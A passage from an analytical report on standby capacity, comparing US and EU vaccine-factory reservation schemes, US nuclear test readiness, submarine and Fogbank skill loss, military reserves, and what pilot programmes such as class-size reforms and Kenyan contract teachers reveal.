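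Poor administration made matters worse. Two sites said they proposed projects and possible partners to BARDA but could not agree with the agency on how to proceed. One revised its proposals several times without success and received conflicting advice from BARDA's experts. BARDA's contracting officers also changed often, and their replacements did not know the contracts well. More money would have helped with some of this, but would not alone have made the government easy to work with.

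### Reserving the sites in 2020

When COVID-19 arrived, BARDA needed the factories and had to pay to keep other customers out. It awarded Emergent an order worth $628 million on 1 June 2020 and Texas A&M an order worth $265 million on 27 July, according to BioProcess International (2020). The amounts it eventually paid, shown in the table above, differed somewhat.

Emergent had told BARDA that several vaccine developers wanted to reserve its capacity until the end of 2021. BARDA argued that it had no time to invite competing offers and had to secure the plant before other customers did. BARDA also said that Emergent was the only contractor in the programme that could make enough of the type of vaccine it wanted within six months. The government had already paid more than two thirds of the cost of refitting the plant.

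With the new money, BARDA placed orders that kept production lines free of other customers. The vaccine developers then signed their own contracts with the sites for production. BARDA also sent experts to the sites, helped them recruit staff and held daily calls with them. The sites said the agency was far more involved and helpful than before.

The factories still had to create quality control systems that a factory in regular use would already have had. Emergent told HHS that it had found cross-contamination, and agreed to stop production from April to July 2021. FDA inspectors later reported breaches of manufacturing rules that could have led one vaccine to contaminate another. BARDA and Emergent ended the contract that November. At Texas A&M, BARDA's auditors found that the main subcontractor had kept inconsistent records and had not always followed its risk assessment procedures. The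 two sites made some vaccine ingredients, but their officials could not tell GAO whether any were used in doses that reached the public. HHS announced in 2022 that it was ending the programme.

It is hard to say how much of the failure came from underuse. Much of GAO's account rests on interviews with BARDA and the sites, and both had reason to blame a lack of funding. A badly run company can contaminate a vaccine even if it has plenty of work. But the 2018 review identified the underuse before the pandemic, so officials did not invent the explanation afterwards. The problems at Texas A&M also suggest that the trouble went beyond one company.

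Officials estimated that keeping three sites ready for five years would have cost $450 million to $900 million. BARDA spent about $780 million in 2020 and 2021 to reserve two of them. Even with steady funding, the sites would have needed emergency money to expand. But the government spent nearly as much as the high estimate for five years of readiness, and got factories that were still learning during the emergency.

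### The EU's reserved factories

In September 2021 the European Commission announced EU FAB, a plan for manufacturers to make part of their capacity available in a crisis. The Commission wanted 700 million doses, half of them within six months of activation, according to Cherki in *HERA, European Commission details its plan for a network*. HaDEA's *EU4Health call to guarantee a fast response to future health emergencies* (2022) set a yearly budget of €160 million and required bidders to already have manufacturing sites in the EU with enough capacity for the doses they promised.

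The contracts the agency signed in June 2023 cover 325 million doses a year, less than half of the original target. They cover three vaccine technologies because nobody knows which will work against the next disease. Pfizer's plants in Ireland and Belgium would make mRNA vaccines, which give the body instructions for making a viral protein. Bilthoven Biologicals would make vector vaccines, which deliver such instructions inside a harmless virus. HIPRA and a partnership of CZ Vaccines and Reig Jofre would make vaccines that contain the protein itself.

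Holmquist, in *Manufacturing capacities for pandemic preparedness*, a 2022 presentation for the Commission's health emergency authority, HERA, explains how the arrangement works. In the preparedness phase, the companies own and run their plants and use them for their regular business. The Commission pays them a preparedness fee, and in return they must be able to start production when it calls on them. It also holds a priority right. The crisis phase then has seven steps:

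1. The EU recognises a public health emergency.
2. The Commission selects one or more vaccines.
3. It signs supply contracts for them.
4. It decides to activate the EU FAB plants.
5. The contracting authority sends the companies a manufacturing call.
6. The crisis phase formally begins.
7. The companies start making and delivering doses.

When the emergency is over, the plants return to the preparedness phase. The fee gives the Commission priority over other customers, but production cannot begin until a suitable vaccine exists, and the Commission pays for the doses separately under the supply contracts. Several of the steps before the manufacturing call depend on officials and vaccine developers, not on the factories.

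This design avoids some of the American problems. Regular business gives the workers practice and keeps the quality systems in use, and the companies do not depend on the government to fill their lines. Each of the six plants costs about €27 million a year on average, slightly below the lower end of the American estimate if we treat euros and dollars as roughly equal. Reserving each dose of yearly capacity costs about €0.49 a year. The total over the maximum eight-year contract would be €1.28 billion.

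There is little evidence yet on whether the plants would perform as promised. The EU had never used its emergency supply rules, which allow it to take special measures to secure medical products in a crisis, according to the European Commission's *Review of the implementation of the operations of the Health Emergency Preparedness* (2025). The plants have therefore probably not faced a real crisis phase. HERA holds regular simulation exercises, but these test coordination between EU institutions. A plant that makes its normal products well might still struggle to switch to an unfamiliar vaccine.

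The EU seems to be continuing the scheme. HaDEA's 2024 work programme lists a contract for reserving capacity under one part of the framework. HERA has also planned a pilot, EU FAB+, which would reserve manufacturing capacity for protective equipment and have suppliers stockpile the equipment.

The European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022) examines the problem that the scheme is meant to solve. Manufacturers fell behind on COVID-19 vaccine deliveries in the first half of 2021, and most of the EU's purchase contracts had no specific provisions for such disruptions. The Commission had little leverage over the companies, and it did not fully analyse the production and supply difficulties until after it had signed most of the contracts. A priority right gives the Commission a stronger position, but it would not help much if every plant were waiting for the same missing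 ingredient. The duty to monitor supply chains and keep stocks may therefore matter as much as the priority right.

### What the EU contracts would have to be worth

The holding rule gives the gain that an EU FAB activation would need to produce for the scheme to be worthwhile. Suppose that an emergency calls for activation once in 50 years on average (h = 2%), that the Commission recognises the need in time in half of those cases (w = 0.5), and that the plants work as planned four times out of five (q = 0.8). These probabilities are guesses. Their product is 0.008, so a yearly cost of €160 million is justified if the gain from readiness, G, exceeds €20 billion.

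That figure is easier to judge per dose. If the contracts bring production forward by six months, they provide about 163 million doses that would otherwise not have been available in that period, so each of these doses must be worth at least €123. If a person needs two doses, the benefit must be at least €246 per person vaccinated. A government that values preventing a death at €1 million, and counts no other benefits, would reach this level if early vaccination prevented one death for every 4,100 people vaccinated.

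This test seems easy to pass for a disease as dangerous as COVID-19 was to older people. It would be harder to pass for a mild disease, or if most doses went to young people at low risk, and easier if shorter lockdowns and fewer lost working days were also counted as benefits.

The six-month figure is more doubtful than the others. Pfizer already operates its plants and would probably make vaccines in a pandemic without a contract, so the contract may speed up production by much less than six months. If it brings production forward by only one month, it provides about 27 million early doses. Each must then be worth about €740, and early vaccination must prevent one death for roughly every 680 people vaccinated.

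The main disadvantage of the EU's approach, compared with building new plants, is that the payer's money may change less (a lower G) because the factories already exist. However, experienced commercial factories are more likely to work (a higher q). The American sites added capacity that the market had not built, but they had a low chance of working. A payer who looks only at a factory's quality will tend to choose the companies that need the money least.

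G is also smaller for the world than for the EU if, as Mohga Kamal-Yanni objected, the contracts mainly change who gets vaccines first.

### American plans since the centres closed

HHS planned to replace the three centres with a consortium, the National Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing Partnership (BioMaP). BARDA told companies in June 2022 that it wanted enough capacity to make vaccines for the whole US population within 130 days of identifying a threat, and for the world within 200 days. Its officials hoped to attract larger manufacturers whose regular commercial work could sustain a skilled workforce, so that the government could pay less to maintain each site. They also planned to use more flexible agreements exempt from the usual federal purchasing rules, because those rules had discouraged companies in the past.

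GAO doubted that this would be enough. It reported in February 2023 that BARDA had no dedicated funding for the consortium and had not prepared a formal budget. BARDA also had only half the contracting staff it needed, and only 13 of its roughly 80 contracting officers had authority to manage the new type of agreement. Officials from one of the former centres warned that, without regular orders, the consortium would exist mostly on paper. HHS accepted GAO's recommendation to plan systematically for such risks.

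At an early industry meeting on the consortium, companies and BARDA discussed fees for keeping plants ready and which commercial work the government could interrupt (Pink Sheet, *Consortium Costs Debated As BARDA, Industry Discuss Plans For Next Pandemic Response*). BARDA stressed that it wanted proven capacity, which was a sensible lesson to draw from the centres. But a company with proven capacity usually has existing customers and will want more compensation if the government interrupts their orders.

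Government priorities can also affect which vaccines a standby factory has available to make. In August 2025 HHS began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. These projects developed vaccines and did not pay factories to wait, but a ready production line is of little use without a vaccine to make. A government that reserves lines while cutting vaccine development may therefore weaken its own preparations.

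BARDA issued its most recent request for proposals, for influenza vaccine, in August 2026. It estimates that protecting the whole US population would take at least 660 million doses, or two per person, which is about 13 times what the centres were supposed to deliver in four months. Only companies that have a licensed influenza vaccine, or that have made one successfully at commercial scale and applied for a licence, can bid. Bidders must identify the production lines that would be available in an emergency and how many doses each could make in 180 days. BARDA is counting on yearly sales of seasonal influenza vaccine to help keep the factories running, so that they don't rely on government money alone.

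The government would buy specific products and services between pandemics, such as virus stocks for starting production, bulk vaccine, storage and testing. These purchases would add to a stockpile and give the workers practice with pandemic strains. BARDA could also pay a disruption fee when its orders displace a company's commercial products on a filling line, which partly addresses the fear that kept customers away from the centres.

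However, the government guarantees each company a minimum of only $50,000 of work over up to ten years, and decides later how much more to order. The centres' contracts were also open-ended, and BARDA placed few orders under them. An influenza vaccine maker can survive years without government orders, as long as people keep buying seasonal vaccines. If demand for those fell sharply, the companies might close lines that the government was counting on, and $50,000 would not be enough to keep them open. The government would then have to pay much more or lose part of its preparedness.

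### Choosing between designs

Between them, BARDA and the EU have maintained dedicated plants with little or no other work, bought priority at plants that serve commercial customers, reserved production slots after an emergency began, and stored finished products. These approaches can be combined.

A contract from the COVID-19 pandemic shows what it can cost to reserve capacity late. In August 2020 the US Army's ACC-APG Natick Contracting Division agreed to pay Grand River Aseptic Manufacturing, a Michigan company, $160.7 million. In return the company reserved all the capacity of one commercial filling line, which puts vaccine into vials, for 12 months and had to keep it ready to work under biological safety rules. The price included new equipment, faster validation, security and payments to retain employees. The vaccine developer had to arrange the actual filling with the company.

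The EU pays almost the same number of euros each year for priority at six plants. The purchases differ, since the American contract gave the government exclusive use of a line and included expansion, while the EU has yet to pay for any doses. But the comparison suggests that reserving capacity before everyone wants it can be much cheaper than waiting until they do.

| Design | Example | Known cost | Main advantage | Main weakness |
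|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated plant with little other work | US centres, 2012–2021 | $30–60 million a year per site to keep ready | Adds capacity that the market would not build | Staff lack practice unless the payer supplies work |
| Priority at a commercial plant | EU FAB | €160 million a year for six plants | Staff and quality systems stay in use | May add little to what the company would do anyway |
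| Slots reserved during an emergency | Michigan filling line, 2020–21 | $160.7 million for one line for a year, including expansion | No cost in quiet years | High price, and capacity may already be taken |
| Stockpile | EU emergency stocks of antidotes and antibiotics | Varies by product | Products are available at once | Works only against known threats, and stocks expire |

Commercial plants are the best choice when the emergency product is similar to one people buy every year. Influenza fits well because a factory can use much of the same equipment, staff and testing for seasonal and pandemic vaccines. Dedicated plants make sense where no such product exists, but the payer must then fund regular work. If there are no customers, that means ordering batches for practice, even if nobody uses them. Paying for the building without guaranteeing orders will probably repeat the American result.

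Commercial partners may also refuse. The EU has been working with 23 member states on a scheme that would guarantee yearly revenue to makers of rarely used antibiotics and similar drugs if they kept their products on the market and delivered orders within 24 hours. The European Commission reported in 2025 that none of the pilots had led to an agreement with a producer. EU FAB did find willing companies, perhaps because they could keep using the reserved lines for their own products.

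Stockpiles avoid much of the uncertainty about whether a factory will start production. By the end of 2024, the EU had signed 13 grant agreements for emergency stocks, mostly against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Countries can draw on these stocks when their own supplies run out. A stockpile works for nerve agent antidotes because doctors already know which drugs they need. It helps much less against a new virus that has no vaccine, although stored ingredients and related vaccines may save time. Some stored doses will expire unused, and whoever funds the stockpile must replace them.

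Stockpiles and reserved factories work well together when the stockpile lasts until the factory can start. A country with three months of protective equipment, for example, can reserve a manufacturer that takes three months to expand, which usually costs less than reserving a faster one. The planned EU FAB+ pilot for protective equipment would try this combination.

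## Keeping expert teams through years without work

A factory that makes seasonal influenza vaccine keeps its staff in practice between pandemics, which the idle American plants could not do. Some expert teams have no such routine work. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, but its government still wants to be able to do so within three years of a president's order. Britain went about a decade between designing one class of nuclear-powered submarine and ordering the next.

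When such work stops, the buildings and documents usually outlast the skill. Experts know much that they have never written down, such as what a faulty reading looks like or which steps in a procedure must be done exactly right. Teams develop routines for handing work from one person to the next, and these can disappear when the team breaks up, even if each member stays competent. Suppliers find other customers or close. Certificates for equipment and operators expire, and the rules may have changed by the time somebody tries to renew them.

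### Nuclear tests after 1992

The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. Congress and President George H. W. Bush then halted testing, and in 1993 President Clinton ordered the Department of Energy to stay able to resume testing within 24 to 36 months. That is still the goal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011), a report to Congress, describes how the country's ability to resume nuclear testing declined. For the first few years, the people and equipment from the last tests were still in place, and officials were confident that they could meet the deadline for a new one. As staff left, reviewers concluded that preparing even a fairly simple test would more realistically take 36 months than 24. In 2003 the department began using money from Congress to update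 its safety analyses, replace expired components, restore measuring instruments and retrain the people who used them. In July 2006 it ran an underground experiment called Unicorn, laid out vertically like a real nuclear test, which exposed many problems. By then the department believed that it could again reliably carry out a test within 24 months. Funding fell after 2006, and since 2010 test readiness has had no separate budget.

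The repair took about three years, while many veterans of the test programme could still teach others. In 2010 a task force that included the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories estimated how long a test would take.

| Type of test | Estimated time from the president's decision |
|---|---|
| Very simple test, to make a political point | 6–10 months |
| Fully instrumented test of a problem in an existing weapon | 24–36 months |
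| Test of a new weapon capability | 36–60 months |

The task force assumed that the president would declare a national emergency, waive safety and environmental laws where necessary, and have all the money he needed. Nobody has checked the estimates by trying to meet them. The shortest estimate is six months, but the Threshold Test Ban Treaty requires 200 days' notice, so the government would have to give notice before the president had decided to test.

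There are other reasons to doubt these figures. When the United States tested regularly, an ordinary test took about 18 months to prepare, so it seems optimistic to expect a depleted team to need only six months longer. The department also acknowledged that its estimates had held steady or improved since 2009 without any improvement in equipment or preparation. The estimates looked better because analysts had started to assume that the president would waive the laws.

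The task has also become easier. The original goal was a test with all the instruments in use before the halt. A 2022 presidential memorandum calls for a test of an existing weapon with limited instruments within 36 months, and assumes that the government will overcome any legal barriers. Because the deadline has stayed roughly the same, it can hide a large decline in the ability to test.

A 2012 National Academies study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that the time needed to resume nuclear testing would depend more on compliance with environmental, health and safety rules than on restoring equipment. Many of these rules did not exist in 1992 or did not apply to nuclear tests then, so the Department of Energy has little idea how long full compliance would take. Retired experts cannot help much with this, because they never worked under the present rules.

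### Practising with related work

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear weapons, keeps its staff in practice mainly through related work, such as subcritical experiments, in which scientists use high explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had conducted 34 subcritical experiments by May 2024, and the NNSA plans to run three a year by the end of the decade. They take place underground and need very fast measurements and large teams, so they use many of the skills a nuclear test would require.

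They leave out other skills that a full test may require, such as lowering a package of several hundred tons into a deep shaft and drilling back down afterwards to collect samples. In 2011 the site still had three large cranes for lowering packages. They were at least 27 years old, and only one had ever held nuclear certification for the heavier packages that planners expected. The manufacturer found them in good overall condition. By contrast, the smaller cranes that staff used for everyday work remained certifiable without any special programme.

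Keeping staff was harder than keeping equipment. The department listed 411 key or critical positions for a test, and 59 of them had nobody assigned. The site's main contractor had filled 155 of its 181 positions with only 128 people, which works only if no one is needed in two positions at the same time. Its vacancies included the project manager, a construction manager and three of four programmers for data analysis. These figures probably overstated the available staff, because the last formal review of the positions dated from 2006, and the figures for Los Alamos, one of the laboratories, from 2003. The databases were out of date partly because there was no money to update them. The department had no funded programme to train replacements for these positions, and no complete way to judge whether a trained replacement was competent.

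In 1997 the department set up a Retiree Corps, whose members could advise on tests and train younger staff. By 2011 it had about 74 members. Their health was declining, and much of their skill applied to technology that the laboratories no longer used. A retiree corps is a cheap way to keep a team's knowledge available for another ten or fifteen years, but it will eventually run out of members unless the team produces more experienced people.

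Computer models, component tests and subcritical experiments now serve most of the purposes that nuclear test explosions once did. According to AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, the laboratory directors have certified every year since 1996 that they can maintain the weapons without explosive tests. These substitutes lower the chance that a test will be needed, h, because a technical fault is less likely to require one. They do little for readiness, q, because modeling a warhead gives no practice in drilling shafts.

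The yearly cost of this readiness is hard to establish. In the 1990s, Congress asked the energy secretary, in *50 USC 2528*, what it would cost to stay six, 18 or 36 months away from a test. Today the money comes from larger programmes, chiefly one for weapons research and engineering. That programme received $3.31 billion for 2026, and the NNSA has requested $4.57 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The holding cost, m, is only the part of this spending that would stop if the government gave up the ability to test, which is probably a small fraction of the total. Sharing people and equipment with other work makes readiness cheap, but it also lets the parts that nobody else uses, such as the shaft-drilling crews, decline without anyone deciding to drop them.

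### The call to resume testing

In October 2025 President Trump called for nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the new tests would not include nuclear explosions (Madhani, 2025, *Trump's nuclear weapons tests will involve 'noncritical explosions,' not atomic blasts*, Associated Press). ExchangeMonitor, a nuclear industry trade publication, repeated the old estimates that it would take 24 to 36 months to prepare a test, or six to ten months for a simple one.

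Other specialists were less confident. Paul Dickman, formerly of Argonne National Laboratory, said that a restart could take years and would need expertise that the government had lost, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The NNSA had once tried to increase readiness by cutting the required preparation time from years to as little as six months. Experts thought this unrealistic because equipment in Nevada had fallen into disrepair or disappeared, according to The New York Times' *Trump’s call to resume nuclear testing after decades*. *America’s Nuclear Test Readiness Posture* describes considerable uncertainty about whether the country could resume testing at all.

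Officials have since talked much more about whether to resume nuclear testing than about whether they could. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like, as The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests* reported. He did not rule out full underground explosions. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in May, Wright said that the weapons' reliability did not require explosive tests, though the president might have other reasons to want them. Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, said that his agency ran more than 1,000 tests a year on the stockpile and that the decision belonged to the president. In these answers, neither man addressed how quickly the site could carry out an explosion.

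If the president decides on a full test, the 24 to 36 months will start only then, and the time since October 2025 will not have shortened the wait unless officials used it to prepare. The site still has work that gives at least some of its staff relevant practice. On 30 September 2026, the NNSA (2026) set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions.

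### The Astute submarines

Britain designed its Vanguard submarines, which carry nuclear missiles, in the 1980s, and in 1997 ordered the first three of a new class of attack submarine, the Astute. In between, the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness shrank from more than 14,000 workers in 1990 to fewer than 6,000 by 1995, and many of its experienced designers left. The Navy had expected the first Astute in 2005, but it did not enter service until 2010. By late 2009 the programme was 57 months late, and the first three boats were about £1.35 billion, or 53%, over budget, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee.

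The gap explains some of this, but nobody can say how much. *Learning from Experience*, a RAND Corporation study by Schank, Lacroix and colleagues for the Ministry of Defence, concluded that the ministry and the private companies had greatly underestimated the effect of the gap. It also blamed the ministry's transfer of responsibilities to private industry, whose effects both sides had underestimated, so a yard that had kept its workforce might still have struggled with the new contract.

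The gap also damaged management and testing skills, which are easy to overlook. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2012), a naval association, these skills fade along with design and engineering skills unless someone deliberately maintains them. It recommends that teams use quiet periods to record both good and bad lessons and the circumstances behind them, because some lessons will not apply to the next design. This is sensible advice, but such records help most when readers have enough experience to recognise a similar situation.

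Britain recovered partly with outside help. From 2003, staff from the American submarine builder Electric Boat, which had kept designing submarines while Barrow had not, helped Barrow with design and planning. A team loses less by shrinking if it can get help from a friendly organisation that is still doing the work. In the holding rule, such help makes a cold start less damaging and so lowers G, the gain from keeping one's own team. But the help must be available in the same emergency, and an ally whose own yards are busy may have no staff to send.

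### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in several American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making it in 1989. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who knew how to do it had retired or left. NNSA considered using a different material, but was confident it could make Fogbank again because it had done so before. It then spent $69 million solving production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late.

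Los Alamos later explained that one of the main difficulties was product quality. Engineers had built a new production line that followed the old process as closely as they could, but the product was not good enough. They eventually found that one of the original raw materials had contained an impurity that the finished product needed, and that modern purification removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even complete notes on the process as they understood it would have left it out.

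More records would probably have helped, given how few there were. But a written procedure covers only the conditions its writers noticed, and production can depend on many others. If a supplier changes its purification method, staff at a working plant see the next batch fail and can trace the cause while they still have samples of the old material. After a decade's pause, several things will have changed at once, so the cause is harder to find. Making a small batch every year or two might have revealed the problem early, but that would have required keeping part of the old plant open.

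Keeping the line open would have avoided a year's delay and the $69 million spent on a restart that eventually succeeded. That sum comes to about $6 million a year over the 11 years from 1989 to 2000. Keeping a plant for hazardous materials open might well have cost more, so closing the line may have been reasonable, but it was a mistake to assume that reopening it would be easy.

### Military reserves

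Armed forces often manage to keep large numbers of people trained on part-time pay. A typical American reservist holds a civilian job and trains one weekend a month and two weeks a year, about 39 days in all. The Reserve Forces Policy Board, which advises the US defense secretary, estimated in 2013 that a reservist who has not been called up costs the government about a third as much as a full-time service member.

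How quickly a reserve unit can mobilise depends heavily on what it does. Air Force reserve units generally aim to deploy within about 72 hours. Many of their pilots fly for airlines, and their aircrew train for many more than the usual 39 days a year. They also depend on full-time mechanics and instructors, so they save less money than other reserve units. Medical and transport units can often be ready within weeks, because nurses and truck drivers do similar work in civilian life.

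Large ground combat units take longest to prepare. The Army called up the 48th Infantry Brigade of the Georgia National Guard for the Gulf War on 30 November 1990 and certified it as ready about 13 weeks later, on 28 February 1991, the day the fighting stopped. Before the war, the three National Guard brigades that the Army called up had estimated that they would need no more than six weeks. GAO found that many of their soldiers were not fully trained for their jobs and that many sergeants had too little leadership training. Few civilian jobs teach people to manoeuvre tanks under fire, and a brigade of several thousand people can rarely practise together on a weekend.

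We can use the holding rule to judge when this delay is acceptable. Suppose a full-time unit costs $300 million a year, a part-time one costs $100 million, and the country needs the unit in 4% of years. If both would perform equally well once ready, the full-time unit is worth the extra $200 million a year only if its earlier arrival brings a gain of more than $5 billion each time it is needed ($200 million ÷ 0.04). A two-week delay for a field hospital will rarely do that much harm, but a 13-week delay for a brigade that has to stop an invasion easily could. Armies therefore tend to keep the units they would need first at full strength and put later ones in reserve.

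### Conditions under which skills last

Real tasks in quiet years seem to matter most. The small cranes in Nevada stayed certifiable because people needed them every week, and the subcritical experiments have kept whole teams working with plutonium underground. Unicorn followed years of similar experiments but still uncovered many problems when the layout became more like that of a real test. Related work preserves the skills it uses, but managers can easily overestimate how many skills that includes.

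Frequent drills help when the task is small enough to rehearse. Thirty-nine days of training a year will keep a truck company competent, but the Gulf War brigades had the same number and fell well short. A drill covers only part of a task that needs thousands of people to act together, or an ingredient that nobody makes any more.

Skills that people also use in civilian jobs are cheap to keep because another employer pays for most of the practice. A reserve corps of AI experts could benefit in the same way if its members worked with current systems in their ordinary jobs. Few civilian employers need the skills of submarine designers or nuclear test crews, so the government has to supply the practice itself.

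Finally, somebody has to find out how far the skill has decayed. The Guard brigades and the Department of Energy both assessed themselves. The brigades' estimates were too low by more than half, at least for the 48th, and the Department's estimates improved when its assumptions changed. An outsider who orders a demanding exercise at short notice gets a much better idea of q than one who reads the team's reports. Such exercises cost money and can embarrass the organisation, which may explain why it rarely asks for them.

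This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Investigators study delays and overruns, so teams that restarted smoothly after a long pause are probably missing from it. There is also an opposite bias, since a team that has decayed will still seem capable if it is never called on. The four cases differ in too many ways to show which condition determined the outcomes. Fogbank suffered from poor planning as well as lost knowledge, and the Astute programme also had a new kind of contract. Most of the failures were in unusual nuclear work, while the reserves that did well do jobs that millions of civilians also do.

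The comparison among reserve units is somewhat better, because the same government trained them under similar rules and readiness still varied with the task. But the Army chose which units to call up, and the combat brigades had the most complicated equipment. Test readiness can also be compared over time within one department. It rose and fell with funding, but the department rated its own capability throughout.

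A payer could get better evidence at moderate cost by calling up a random selection of standby teams every year without warning and publishing how long each one took to start working. Within a few years, the results would show which kinds of team keep their skill and roughly how fast the others lose it.

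## What pilot programmes show and what they fail to preserve

An unannounced call-up can test only an existing team, so a government without one usually begins with a pilot, a small version of a programme that it might later expand. A pilot can show whether the method works, and it can leave behind people, suppliers and procedures that a larger programme can build on. But many pilots provide only information, sometimes about a different programme from the one the government would eventually run.

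### What a trial shop is worth

Suppose a company is considering opening shops in a foreign country. Each shop costs 8 to open and will be worth 10 if local demand is high or 5 if it is low. The two outcomes are equally likely, so a shop is worth 7.5 on average. If the company had to decide on all its shops today, it should open none.

Now suppose the company opens one shop, at an expected loss of 0.5, and watches it for a year. If demand is high, the company opens a second shop and gains 2. If demand is low, it stops. The expected gain from the second shop is 0.5 × 2 = 1 a year from now, or about 0.91 today at a discount rate of 10%. Subtracting the 0.5 leaves the company about 0.41 ahead. If a good result led to ten more shops, the expected gain from them would be about 9.1, for the same initial loss of 0.5.

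Like the findings from an exploratory oil well, this information has value only because it can change the decision. If each shop were worth either 14 or 9, the company would open them all immediately, and a trial would only delay the profits. In *Product development with value-enhancing options*, Koussis, Martzoukos and Trigeorgis (2007) use a formal model of pilots and research and similarly find that exploration matters most when a project is close to breaking even and less when it is clearly worthwhile. They make an exception for projects that the company can still improve, because what it learns can guide the improvements.

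The trial's result must also predict what will happen later. If the second shop matches the first only 80% of the time, then after a good first year it is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, and the expected gain from opening it falls to about 0.45 today, less than the 0.5 that the trial costs. The trial pays only if the match is at least 82%. The match could easily be lower if the company gives the first shop its best manager and best street.

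### What remains when the pilot ends

In the model of Koussis and colleagues, early steps can also make later ones cheaper or more effective, because people learn by doing. Suppose the first shop's manager learns enough to cut the cost of opening the second from 8 to 7. The expected gain from the second shop rises from 0.91 to 1.36. If she leaves during the year, the company still knows that demand is high, but must pay the full 8. It should therefore be willing to spend up to about 0.45 today to keep her.

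*Compound Real Option Valuation with Phase-Specific Volatility* (Cassimon, Engelen and Yordanov, 2011) describes software development as a compound option running from design to coding, testing and launch. Each successful phase produces something the next one needs, since the testers work on the code the programmers wrote. A public pilot, by contrast, may produce only an evaluation report, which does little to shorten the lead time once the staff have left.

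### Small classes in Tennessee and California

In the late 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned 11,571 pupils and their teachers to classes within their schools, from kindergarten to third grade. The small classes had about seven fewer pupils than the others. Krueger's *Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions* (1999) estimates that test scores rose by four percentile points in the first year that pupils attended a small class, and that their advantage grew by about one point in each later year. Many pupils left or joined during the trial, which makes the results for the higher grades less certain. But the trial is still good evidence that smaller classes help when a school has the teachers to staff them.

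Laws to reduce class sizes became popular after the trial. *Class Size and Student Outcomes* (Chingos, 2012) reports that at least 24 states have required or encouraged limits on class size in recent decades. But *Evidence, Politics, and the Class Size Debate* argues that the trial provides only limited evidence for broad reductions.

California went furthest, beginning in 1996 to cut classes in the same grades from about 30 pupils to 20, at a cost of more than $1 billion a year. The reform created 25,000 new teaching posts in two years, and schools filled many of them with people who had no teaching experience or lacked full certification. Some experienced teachers left poor districts for new posts in richer ones. Tennessee's comparison of small and large classes within the same schools could not have revealed these problems, because Tennessee did not need to staff small classes across the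 whole state at once.

Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, studied average scores in second to fourth grade from 1997 to 2001. They compared each grade with other grades in the same school and with the same grade in other years. For example, if third-grade classes shrank while the school's other classes did not, they could check whether third-grade scores rose relative to the rest. This method removes the influence of anything that affected the whole school, such as a change of head teacher, but not of changes that affected only one grade just as its classes shrank.

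Reducing class size by ten pupils raised scores by about 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.06 in reading. The standard deviation here measures how widely schools' average scores are spread. Having a first-year teacher instead of one with at least two years' experience lowered scores by 0.10 and 0.07, so on average a child who moved into a smaller class with a first-year teacher gained almost nothing.

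However, this does not mean the reform failed, because most children did not have a new teacher. In 1997 about 12% of teachers in these grades were in their first year. Even if the reform had brought in all of them, the average loss in mathematics would have been only about 0.012. Jepsen and Rivkin also simulated the three grades combined and estimated an early gain in mathematics of 0.116, compared with 0.126 if teachers' experience and certification had not changed.

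Poorer schools gained less at first, partly because they were slower to join. The early gain was 0.131 in schools with few poor pupils and 0.099 in poor schools where most pupils were black or Hispanic. By 2001 the share of first-year teachers had fallen to about 6%, and the gains had risen to 0.169 and 0.160. Jepsen and Rivkin's earlier version of the research, *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, reported that weaker teaching partly or fully cancelled the gains in schools with mostly black pupils. The effect is much milder in their 2009 results.

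New teachers therefore explain little of the difference between California and Tennessee, where cutting classes by seven pupils raised kindergarten scores by 0.20 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the grades and tests differed. Jepsen and Rivkin suggest that California's schools may have had trouble adding classrooms, and that some combined pupils from different grades to keep classes small. Experience and certification are also weak measures of how well somebody teaches. Jepsen and Rivkin found no sign that schools hired worse teachers in years of heavier hiring, but their data begin after the largest wave.

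A school system that cuts class sizes can tolerate a few weak years at the start if classes then stay small for decades. In an emergency, those first years may be the only ones that matter, and the American vaccine plants were still learning to work at scale when the government needed their doses.

California also made it hard to learn from its own expansion. It had no statewide tests before the 1997–98 school year, so nobody could compare scores before and after the reform. By 1998 more than 90% of schools had already joined it in first and second grade, which left few schools to compare them with.

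### Contract teachers in Kenya

Kenya's expansion of a different programme allowed a much better test. The programme hired extra teachers on short-term contracts to reduce class sizes and give teachers a stronger incentive to perform well. Earlier randomised trials in western Kenya and India had found that contract teachers significantly raised test scores, according to *Scaling-up Proven Education Interventions* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2012). When the Kenyan government began to expand the idea nationwide, the same researchers studied a randomised first phase, which covered 192 government primary schools in 2010 and 2011, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*.

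An international charity ran the programme in some schools and the Ministry of Education ran it in others, in parallel in all eight provinces and with identical teacher contracts. Scores in mathematics and English rose by 0.19 standard deviations where the charity ran it and did not rise where the ministry did, according to the summary of an early draft that the economist Blattman posted on his website. The final paper, *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018), reports the same contrast.

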